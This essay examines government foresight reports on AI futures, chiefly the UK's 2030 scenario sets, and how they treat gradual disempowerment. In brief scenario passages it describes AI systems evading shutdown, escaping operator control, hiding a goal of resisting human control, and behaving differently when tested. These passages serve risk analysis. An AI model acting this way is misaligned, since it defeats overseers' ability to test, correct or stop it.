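# Government foresight reports on AI futures and their treatment of gradual societal change

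## What government foresight reports are and what counts as gradual change

A government foresight report is a published study of several possible futures, written to help officials decide what to do now. It usually centres on contrasting scenarios, each a coherent account of how the world might look some years ahead, normally with no probability attached. Several governments have written such reports about artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, set out five scenarios for AI in 2030. They range from one in which progress is slower and less disruptive than people expected, to one in which progress takes off, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article by the news site Global Government Forum.

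Foresight reports are normally sponsored by public bodies that also hope to use the results. In the UK, the Government Office for Science runs projects for other departments. Canada has a federal foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior intelligence analysts, long did this work. The European Commission has its own foresight staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a Strategic Foresight Unit. According to an OECD (2026) presentation to a European Union committee, the unit supports member governments as well as the organisation's own policy work.

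The terminology in this field is loose. *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, from the Government Office for Science, uses "futures thinking" for the general approach and "foresight" for the use of particular methods, but "Foresight" is also the brand name of the Office's long-running series of projects. All of these involve studying several possible futures in an organised way to inform present decisions rather than to predict.

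### Scenarios, forecasts, risk registers and policy papers

Forecasters project past trends forward. They may produce high, medium and low versions, but all three assume that the system works in the same way. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for officials, argues that this makes forecasts unreliable over long periods. For example, a treasury projecting income tax receipts for 2045 from the last thirty years of data could vary the growth rate and still assume that most people will earn wages. Scenario writers let the system itself change. The manual illustrates this with a cone that widens with distance from the present, with current trends running down the middle and other plausible futures around them.

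A risk register is a scored list of things that could go wrong. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the UK government compiles its register. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The likelihood score covers the next five years, or only two for malicious acts because attackers change their methods quickly. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5 to 25 per cent chance.

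This scoring needs an event that either happens within the window or does not, so it fits slow change badly, as the UK government has acknowledged. The government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, from chronic risks, which "gradually erode the economy, security, or way of life over many years". The guide lists the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance. In July 2025 the government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 26 such risks, using foresight methods because it judged probabilistic assessment less effective for risks that are systemic and enduring. Even there, one worked exercise still focuses on an event. It combines AI, cyber security and skills shortages in a story about AI-designed ransomware and firms that cannot hire enough defenders, where the slow change matters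 because it makes an attack worse.

In a written answer in February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the science department also keeps an AI risk register, which covers national security, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

Unlike a policy paper, a foresight report does not commit a government to a course of action or propose one. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025), from the Government Office for Science, includes the disclaimer "This is not a statement of government policy", and the OECD stresses that the 25 possible disruptions in its *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* are not predictions. Such disclaimers allow a report to describe mass unemployment or a powerless parliament without a minister having to answer for it, but they also mean that nobody has to act on the report.

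### How officials build scenarios

In the Government Office for Science's manual, which is typical of the field, a team first agrees a scoping question that fixes the subject, the time frame and the decisions at stake. It then scans for trends and early signs of change, and writes up each one in about a page. Next it lists the drivers, the forces likely to shape the policy area, under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings so that no field is overlooked. The team plots each driver on a grid by importance and certainty. Drivers that are important and fairly certain need action now. Important drivers with an uncertain outcome are the critical uncertainties, and the team builds its scenarios from them.

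The team describes two plausible extremes for each critical uncertainty, which form the ends of an axis of uncertainty. It then picks two axes and crosses them to produce four scenarios. The axes should be independent, because if one largely determines the other, two of the four scenarios will be hardly possible.

In a hypothetical case, a finance ministry wants to know whether contributions from wages can still pay for pensions in 2045. Its officials choose two critical uncertainties: whether AI systems mostly help people do their jobs or mostly replace them, and whether a few investors or most households own those systems. Combining the possible outcomes gives four futures, and the officials name each after a form of ownership.

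- Cooperative: AI helps workers and ownership is wide. Most adults have a job and a modest shareholding.
- Franchise: AI helps workers and ownership is narrow. People keep their jobs but rent the tools they work with.
- Trust: AI replaces most office workers and ownership is wide. Families live largely on dividends.
- Estate: AI replaces most office workers and ownership is narrow. The ministry relies on the tax payments of a dozen firms.

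The officials now write a narrative for each corner, covering work, schooling, politics and daily life. The manual warns them against giving their preferred future a flattering name and against writing pure utopias or nightmares, since most real futures mix the two.

Stress-testing comes next. Officials take each policy option into each future in turn, accept that world as given, and judge whether the option would be robust, redundant or in need of modification there. The ministry's results might look like this:

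| Policy option | Cooperative | Franchise | Trust | Estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay pensions from wage contributions | Robust | Robust | Modify | Modify |
| Retrain office workers | Robust | Robust | Redundant | Redundant |
| Build a public fund of AI company shares | Redundant | Robust | Redundant | Modify |

No option works unchanged in all four futures. Retraining becomes a contingency plan for the two futures that still have office jobs to train for. The share fund needs modification in Estate, where by 2045 the shares cost more than the ministry can raise. The fund helps there only if it starts buying many years earlier.

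The grid leaves out that last point about timing because it shows only where a society ends up, not how it got there. Backcasting fills part of this gap by having the team pick a preferred future, say Trust, and work backwards. For households to live on dividends in 2045, the fund must hold a large stake by 2035, so parliament must pass the enabling law by about 2030. The team then marks each event as wholly, partly or not at all within its control, and plans accordingly.

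There are other ways to build a set of scenarios than with two axes. In general morphological analysis, a team lists the possible end states of several factors and rules out combinations that could not occur together. The UK's first AI scenarios were built this way. Another method starts from four standard plots that the futures scholar Jim Dator drew from a large collection of images of the future: continued growth, collapse, a disciplined society and transformation. The choice of method matters for slow change because, in a two-axis set, anything that is not an axis appears only as background detail in the narratives, and only if the writers think of it.

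### Gradual change and structural risk

Gradual societal change builds up through many ordinary decisions, with no single event that marks it. Each decision has a sensible local reason, but nobody chooses the combined result. For example, a hospital might let an AI system draft its discharge letters, and two years later let it rank the waiting list. A bank might stop hiring trainees because software does their work, and after a decade have few senior staff who learned the job from the bottom up.

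Gradual change differs from an accident, in which an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way its makers did not intend, and from an attack, in which someone uses the system to do harm. It also differs from a sudden breakthrough, which is a jump in what AI systems can do within a short time. A breakthrough may greatly speed up gradual change, but the change itself is how people and institutions reorganize afterwards, which usually takes longer.

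The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the best-known attempt to give such processes a place in AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and that both categories direct attention to the careless engineer or malicious user at the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes the incentives that everyone faces. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as their builders intended and no one misused them, but interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on a prominent but still contested reading helped to start the war and widen it.

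Their test for a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would stay about the same if one person had behaved differently. If it would, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Existing structures also influence AI, for example through commercial pressure. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky driving would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit at the time.

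A structural dynamic is a process driven by incentives and institutions that no one actor chooses or controls. Most of the gradual changes that matter for AI are structural in this sense, but a structural risk can also end very suddenly. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is AI that makes nuclear forces easier to find and so tempts states to strike first in a crisis. Their list also includes slower changes, such as labour displacement, monopoly and the erosion of privacy.

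### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument about where such dynamics could lead. It starts from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people control institutions explicitly, by voting, suing, and choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and until now culture has needed human beings to make it and pass it on. An institution that treats people badly enough loses the participation it depends on.

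AI can weaken institutions' need for people. If AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, companies, ministries and media firms face pressure to replace people with them, and those that refuse fall behind. As institutions rely less on people, they have less incentive to keep them healthy, educated and content. The formal controls remain, but people have less leverage to enforce them, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs costs the employer nothing. Where an institution already served people poorly, AI may also make it more effective at whatever it was doing instead.

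The losses then reinforce one another. Citizens might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but firms that gain from replacing workers can spend their profits on shaping law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state could become effectively irreversible, and might even end in human extinction. This loss could occur without any AI system plotting or malfunctioning, even if each did what its operator asked.

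The most common comparison is with states that live on oil. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as governments that draw their income from oil rents rather than their citizens' labour, and adds that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries with generous public spending. The comparison still supports the weaker claim that a government can be generous without needing its citizens' taxes, but that its citizens then have less leverage if the generosity stops.

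People can therefore be disempowered without being poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but lose any meaningful say over civilisation's direction, through delegations that were each reasonable. It calls the loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no critical event, but other writers imagine slow change that ends violently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, describes minor disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

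### The objection that people would notice and correct it

People can see jobs disappear, and they can respond through votes, courts and property. The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the economic part of this argument well. Even if wages vanish, it argues, someone owns the machines, and by default the owners are human. If AI systems somehow earned their own incomes, governments could tax those incomes at more than half and distribute the proceeds. People with money would still decide what culture gets made, because they would pay for it. Slow problems also leave time to respond, since society will understand them better once they begin and can use AI to help solve them. The essay also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, if the systems are competent and really act in people's interests.

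Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that slows the process down. They also show the public sliding towards catastrophe without organised opposition, although people have organised against disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may organise better than the weavers did. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their institutions differ so much, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global outcome.

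The reply is that the means of correction also weaken. Ownership is already very unequal, and votes have less influence when officials can govern without voters' cooperation. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, reports her view that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could formally survive but lose their effect, without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. The history of resistance does not settle the matter either, since Jedlička himself acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting success.

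The two camps agree on more than they seem to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could concentrate power in a small number of owners, executives and officials, but its author finds it implausible that those few would also lose control unless the AI systems themselves went wrong. This difference matters for the question of human extinction but much less for a finance ministry, because on either view most citizens could lose most of their leverage. For policy, the relevant disagreement is whether correction would come while people still have something to bargain with.

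### What to look for in a report

Seven dynamics recur in this literature, and most of them appear in Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Readers can check any government report on AI futures for these dynamics.

- Labour displacement: AI systems replace workers, as opposed to helping them. Wages shrink as a share of income and strikes lose their force.
- Concentration of wealth and power: income moves to the owners of AI systems, and the largest firms gain most if AI rewards size.
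- Delegation of decisions: managers, officials and households let AI systems decide, until people are out of the loop, meaning that the systems act with little or no human review at the time.
- Dependence and loss of skill: people stop practising a task and can no longer check the machine's work or take it back.
- Erosion of trust and shared information: citizens cannot tell what is genuine, or no longer see the same news, and find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.
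- Change in personal relationships: AI systems become companions, carers and teachers. Jedlička expects effects on family life, upbringing and the care of the old, and expects attachment in some people and revolt in others.
- The state's falling reliance on its citizens: governments draw revenue and administrative capacity from AI, and need less from the population.

Finding one of these words in a report proves little, since almost any account of AI mentions jobs. Four questions get further.

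A foresight report can treat a gradual change as a driver of its scenarios or as a side effect. The Government Office for Science's Net Zero Society project, which explored how British life might change by 2050, made social cohesion and trust in institutions one of its two axes, so officials could test a policy in both a high-trust and a low-trust country. They could not have done this systematically if trust had appeared only as a remark in the narratives.

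One test of whether a report covers gradual change is whether it describes a path over time. Many scenarios describe only a single year. A report may include a careful capability trajectory (an assumed path for what AI systems can do by a given date) without showing when a profession stopped training recruits or when a ministry lost the staff who could check its software. Without a timeline of such social changes, an official cannot tell which year was the last good one to act.

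A good account of a gradual change explains how it affects other changes. Separate chapters on jobs and democracy are not enough if neither explains how lost wages weaken voters. Jedlička's criticism also applies here, because the account should include the links that slow a process down, such as unions, courts and angry electorates.

The hardest of the four criteria to satisfy requires a future in which AI works as intended and people still lose influence. If every bad future in a set results from a malfunction, an attack or a rogue system, then safer AI looks like a remedy for all of them, and officials never test their policies against a future in which AI is safe but citizens no longer have influence.

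## The United Kingdom's first AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first AI scenarios quickly because the UK was hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It did its research between April and September that year. In October it published short versions of five scenarios in an annex to the government's discussion paper for the summit, and promised a full report "shortly".

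The full report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has January 2024 on its cover, but officials added it to the UK government's collection of summit papers, *Frontier AI* (2023), only on 28 April 2025, according to the collection's publication page. Neither the page nor the report gives a reason for the delay. GO-Science admits that it worked in haste and may have missed some evidence and perspectives, but haste cannot account for the fifteen months between the cover date and publication. For a year and a half, outsiders could read the stories but not the full method, the scores or the results of the public workshops.

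### Slow change in the summit papers

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out a narrow agenda focused on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The discussion at Bletchley was somewhat broader. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, groups it under four headings, one of which is "AI safety and societal diffusion".

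The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, groups risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Officials were fairly relaxed about jobs. They wrote that new technology often causes temporary disruption while workers move to other jobs, but called the effects of AI uncertain. The paper's strongest passage on gradual change is in its discussion of loss of control. AI systems might actively seek influence, but people might also gradually hand over important decisions because the systems are cheaper or because competitors already use them. As production comes to depend on AI, taking control back becomes more expensive. Society could then drift in a harmful direction no developer had planned. As with climate change, many people might recognise the problem and still find it hard to stop.

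Kulveit and colleagues later made much the same argument about AI that works as intended. The government's version concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, so an official could reasonably conclude that better alignment would solve the problem.

The annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), treats overreliance as a risk in its own right. GO-Science sorted future risks into eight categories, including loss of human control, help for malicious actors, AI's effects on social, political and economic systems, and overreliance "which cannot subsequently be unpicked". The annex also describes overreliance as one of three pathways to catastrophe, in which people give AI more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they do not fully understand. Many of the experts thought any existential threat highly unlikely.

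GO-Science then listed the capabilities that would make such a threat more likely: autonomy, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, situational awareness (for instance, behaving differently in training and in real use) and self-improvement. All five are properties of the AI system, so an official could monitor them without learning whether a hospital or a bank could still work without its software. The annex has no comparable list of warning signs for overreliance, although it acknowledges that more behavioural and social science research would have complemented the work.

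### From 32 futures to five

GO-Science combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis. It used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertainties, from the supply of computer chips to public sentiment, and then grouped them into five critical uncertainties. For each of the five, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
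|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement under human oversight | Early artificial general intelligence that acts alone and improves itself |
| Ownership and access | Large companies control access | Start-ups and open source developers spread AI widely |
| Safety | Safeguards keep pace with AI | Safeguards fall behind |
| Level of use | AI is part of daily life, companies disclose it, and the public has a say | Few attractive products, hidden use, and nobody asks the public |
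| Global cooperation | Shared resources and aligned rules | Diverging rules and more conflict |

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so this took 40 comparisons. Rejecting one pair of outcomes removes the eight combinations that contain it, a quarter of the total. This process, which GO-Science describes as impact mapping and morphological analysis, left 13 combinations. Experts voted on those, and the team settled on five that it considered sufficiently diverse and interesting.

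GO-Science has not published the rejected pairs, but a plausible reconstruction is possible from the experts' published views on which outcomes fit together. The experts associated global cooperation with controlled access, reasoning that countries find it difficult to cooperate when anyone can obtain the technology. If the team therefore rejected the pair "open access" and "higher global cooperation", that would have removed all eight futures containing both, whether AI was strong or weak, safe or unsafe, popular or ignored. One of the eight might be a world in which thirty governments jointly fund and inspect an open model, and it would have been removed without anyone considering it as a whole. The final set fits this reconstruction, since both scenarios with open access score low on cooperation, but futures containing the pair could also have survived the pruning and lost the vote.

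This kind of pruning favours futures whose parts already seemed to fit together in 2023, but some unexpected combinations survived. The experts expected open access and weaker AI to go together, yet one of the final five scenarios combines open access with the strongest AI, and in AI Disappoints, AI is weak but large companies stay in charge. The vote for interesting scenarios probably helped unusual futures that were dramatic. It is less clear that it would help one in which little happens by 2030 except that people find it harder to do without AI.

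For gradual change, the wording of the extremes mattered more than the pruning that followed. High use includes disclosure and public consultation, while low use includes concealment and neglect. A society that uses AI everywhere, often without knowing it or having agreed to it, therefore fits neither end of the axis, and no combination of extremes can produce it. GO-Science called its extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and restored detail when it wrote the narratives. Its revised report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), corrected a related problem by separating labour displacement from use.

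The published expert counts differ because they cover different work. In the 2023 annex, "over 50" refers to everyone who contributed to the whole paper on future risks, and "over 30" to the experts from industry and academia who helped with the scenarios, with government departments counted separately. The "over 70" in the full report includes people from government and later rounds of peer review, and in one passage covers both documents.

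The full report names 29 outside experts. Six worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose products the scenarios cover. The list includes a professor of economics, a professor of law and the holder of a chair in AI ethics, but nobody whose listed post is in sociology or at a trade union. This may help explain why the scenarios describe AI systems in more detail than the institutions around them.

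### The five scenarios

All five scenarios are "policy off", meaning that the UK government introduces no new AI policy before 2030. GO-Science calls this implausible, but chose it so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of its experts thought reaching one would require government action. A passage before the narratives briefly describes the benefits AI could bring, such as less isolation and more free time.

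Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, where 5 means the strongest AI, the most open access, the safest systems, the heaviest use and the most cooperation.

| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI Wild West | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
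| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI mostly helps workers and leaves them time to adapt until the late 2020s, when open source developers join several narrow systems together and get highly autonomous agents. Start-ups with skilled staff then overtake everyone else. A few fast-moving users make medical discoveries, while others attack public services or cause accidents. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorists working on biological weapons.

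In the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a few large companies sell reliable systems for specific tasks. Employers use them to replace staff, mainly in IT, accounting, taxis and freight. Productivity rises, employment and wages fall, and a new class of "AI managers" does well. The public turns against AI because of unemployment and poverty, although many users consider the systems technically safe.

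In the AI Wild West scenario, many countries, including authoritarian ones, produce a large number of moderately capable AI products. Criminals clone voices and faces, fraud holds back the economy, and the authorities cannot keep up. Schools struggle to teach children who have become confused about what a fact is, and more people disengage from democratic processes.

In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a large company launches a system it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. Life has mostly improved up to that point, and some employers have introduced shorter working weeks. But evaluators suspect that the system behaves differently when it detects a test, and society already relies on AI so heavily that a pause would be difficult.

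AI Disappoints describes slow progress, a brief financial crisis and a bored public. Investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing. Companies build AI into their services without calling it AI, so people pay less attention to its effects on online addiction and political polarisation.

Parts of the set dated quickly. In AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision. But GO-Science's 2026 report cites figures from the evaluation organisation METR showing that the length of software task leading systems can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI Wild West was more accurate about competition from abroad. The Chinese firm DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained system in January 2025, three months before the full scenarios became public.

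### How the scenarios treat gradual change

Ownership of AI is a driver in these scenarios, so officials can compare a world with a few dominant companies to one with many developers. Jobs, skills and personal relationships mostly appear as consequences in the narratives, or in two lists outside them. One list contains changes that GO-Science thought fairly certain, such as the spread of machine learning through health care and banking. GO-Science left these changes in the background of all five scenarios.

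The other list contains "wildcards", radical outcomes that GO-Science considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In "social dilution", people become less sociable because AI meets their social needs. In "technocratic societies", AI replaces many jobs, states come to rely on AI systems, and technology companies can influence world events at least as effectively as governments.

The second of these is close to gradual disempowerment. GO-Science suggested using wildcards as shocks for testing plans, which suits a sudden event but not this wildcard. A team facing a shock asks how it would respond on the day, but dependence on a supplier doesn't begin on a particular day, and it may grow through contracts the team is about to sign.

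Each scenario partly explains how its future came about, through a short history of the 2020s and a list of turning points in 2025, though many of these are events such as a chip shortage or a medical breakthrough. AI Disrupts the Workforce comes closest to explaining a slow process through ordinary business decisions. A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrower systems, sellers find these easier to roll out, and long-lasting inflation keeps labour expensive compared with AI. Even so, a reader cannot tell when an accountancy firm stopped training juniors. The horizon is also short for social change, since children who started school in 2023 will still be there in 2030.

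The same scenario has the best account of how changes affect one another. Unemployment and unequal wages weaken social cohesion, protests follow, and strikes have limited effect in heavily automated sectors. It also includes some of the constraints on change that Jedlička found missing elsewhere, such as strong unions that limit job losses in the public sector and regulation that slows automation in construction. But GO-Science lists higher tax revenues among the opportunities here, although employment and wages are falling. A government in that position would depend more on company profits and less on wage earners for revenue, and the scenario does not cover how this would affect voters' leverage.

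AI Disrupts the Workforce also comes fairly close to describing a future in which AI works as intended but people still lose influence. It has the highest safety score of the five, and GO-Science concluded from it that policymakers must look beyond the control and misuse of AI systems, which was a useful correction to the summit's agenda. People in the scenario lose income and bargaining power at work, but it does not cover whether they also lose political influence. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge has deeper dependence and more concentrated power, but its main danger is again that the system might escape control or fall into the wrong hands.

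### What 32 members of the public said

GO-Science also commissioned the research company Thinks, with support from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to find out how people reacted to the finished scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. They each attended an in-person workshop, where they ranked the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, discussed the five scenarios, and then reconsidered their ranking. In a second workshop, held online, they reviewed the researchers' findings and discussed who should act. GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked.

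Participants agreed that safety mattered most and should never be sacrificed for capability. This result partly reflects the options they were given to rank, which did not include keeping their jobs or having a say in how AI was used. The scenarios also deliberately emphasised risks, as the facilitators told participants, although participants had expressed more worry than excitement before seeing them.

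Participants regarded job losses as inevitable and expected older people to suffer most. They wanted the government to stop companies making staff redundant, and to use taxes to fund retraining. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, where, as one of them put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

The slow changes participants raised were mostly ones the experts had already mentioned, but participants gave them more weight. They named the loss of social connections, autonomy and skills among the key risks, and raised the loss of human contact in more than one scenario. GO-Science had covered much of this only in the "social dilution" wildcard and in remarks about overreliance. Participants also worried that people would grow lazy and that nobody would remember how to do certain tasks if AI failed.

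Workshop participants discussing AI Disrupts the Workforce asked how an economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. The experts seem to have missed this question. The scenario describes productivity rising while employment and wages fall, but does not explain who buys the extra output. The workshops discussed scenarios that GO-Science had already built, so the question came too late to shape them.

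### Use in government

The earliest documented use of the scenarios was at the summit, whose background reading included the short versions. The acknowledgements in GO-Science's full report list twenty public bodies that contributed to the working group, the steering group or the scenario workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office, the Department for Education and the intelligence agency GCHQ. These bodies therefore knew the scenarios well before the public did, but this does not establish that any of them changed a policy as a result.

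The evidence here that the scenarios were used after publication comes from GO-Science, which produced them. In its 2026 report introducing the next version, GO-Science wrote that departments had used the first set widely to stress-test policies and that it remained in "regular demand". The report identifies no department that used the scenarios and no decision that changed as a result. It is also unclear when they were used, since the foreword could refer to any time since 2023, while the introduction refers to the period after release in 2025. Independent evidence could include an auditor's review or a department's own record of a policy it had changed after testing it against the five futures.

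## The United Kingdom's revised AI scenarios of 2026

GO-Science published its second set of AI scenarios on 15 June 2026, about fourteen months after the first set became public. It worked with the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says she hopes departments will treat the set as "a shared baseline" for long-term planning. The horizon is still 2030, so the new scenarios cover four years instead of the seven covered by the first set.

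### What GO-Science changed

The team kept the first set's five critical uncertainties, with small adjustments, and rewrote the evidence behind them. Its most useful change was adding labour displacement as a sixth. The first set had treated jobs as part of how widely people use AI, and GO-Science separated the two after feedback from peer reviewers. The adoption axis now covers how widely people use AI and how much freedom they give it, while the displacement axis covers whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them. Officials can therefore consider a country in which nearly every nurse and solicitor uses AI but few lose their jobs.

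GO-Science also renamed "Safety" as "Security", explaining only that some titles needed to reflect their content more clearly. The axis still covers whether AI systems do what their operators intend, whether people can understand and control them, and how much harm malicious users cause. The new name could mislead readers in government, where security usually means protection from hostile people, because much of the axis concerns systems that go wrong with no hostile person involved. GO-Science still uses the old word in places, including the annex that compares the two sets.

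Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations. GO-Science describes its method as unchanged, but it does not report repeating the elimination and voting that produced the first set of scenarios. It seems to have revised the old ones. Four of the five new scenarios have a close predecessor. GO-Science added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That scenario replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes moved into Take-Off.

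One revision fixed a flaw in the old scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which employers replaced large numbers of staff although AI adoption scored only 3 out of 5. Its successor, Transformation Economy, scores 5 for adoption because many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread.

### The five scenarios

Whether a high score is desirable depends on the measure. A 5 for security means that AI systems act as intended and misuse is less frequent, but a 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption means widespread use. The scores below come from the headings of the narratives. GO-Science's chart descriptions and annex give different scores in a few places. For example, the annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

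| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and specialised data. AI writes nearly all software and works about as well as a competent assistant on well-defined tasks, but still sometimes needs a person to step in. A fall in AI shares in 2028 holds back the British economy without causing a recession. Public opposition deters some hospitals, schools and courts from using AI, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff doing routine work.

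Open Frontier assumes the same AI capabilities but a different market. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses turn to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models become the default outside the United States and Europe. Firms in finance, technology and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals and states run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and a few AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

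In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. People still review the work. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. After some dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards, though they struggle to check who complies.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is of the same quality from 2029, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) run entire projects, and British unemployment rises to recession levels. Much of the profit goes abroad. Large protests break out, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics.

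In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and by 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost every cognitive task. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls access to them, while China races to catch up. The leading system already runs critical systems, and its operators fail to recognise that it has acquired a goal of resisting human control. The economy grows as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels and most of the gains go to people who own assets.

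### How the same AI produces a boom and a slump

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe AI capabilities in nearly identical terms. In both, systems are fairly secure and patients get better diagnosis and treatment. Their scores differ most on cooperation (5 against 1), followed by distribution and displacement (two points each). They differ by only one point on adoption, but that point covers much of the change in how employers work.

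The two futures would affect an insurer with 200 claims handlers differently. In Augmented Growth, law and custom require a person to sign off each claim, and computing power is scarce. The insurer keeps its handlers, gives each a team of AI agents and sells more policies. Pay rises with output, and the handlers spend the extra money on restaurants and building work, which creates jobs in those industries too. In Transformation Economy, a new rival runs almost entirely on agents. The insurer decides that the legal risk of dropping the sign-off is smaller than the risk of losing its customers, and dismisses most of the handlers. About half find other work, often for less pay. The dismissed handlers spend less, so restaurants lose business.

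Members of the public had asked who would buy the extra output in the first set of scenarios. In Transformation Economy, too few people buy it, and the lost spending cancels nearly all the growth expected from AI. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing even though millions of people have lost their jobs.

The narratives explain the difference, which the scores alone cannot do because displacement is itself an axis that GO-Science could set at 2 or 4. Scarce computing power matters more to the difference than the table suggests. GO-Science moved such constraints into the capability axis, where both scenarios score 3, yet shortages hold back automation in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy an AI replacement is substantially cheaper than a human employee. If the shortage helps to protect jobs, a government that builds data centres to raise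 growth also weakens that protection.

Augmented Growth may be an early stage of Transformation Economy. GO-Science says that one scenario could turn into another, and in its outlook to 2040 it warns that the social, physical and legal reasons for keeping people in the loop may stop applying to more and more occupations. The result could be lasting unemployment, or a large movement of workers into care, entertainment and teaching. A department that finds its policy robust in Augmented Growth should therefore ask how long the boom would last and what the policy would achieve in the extra years.

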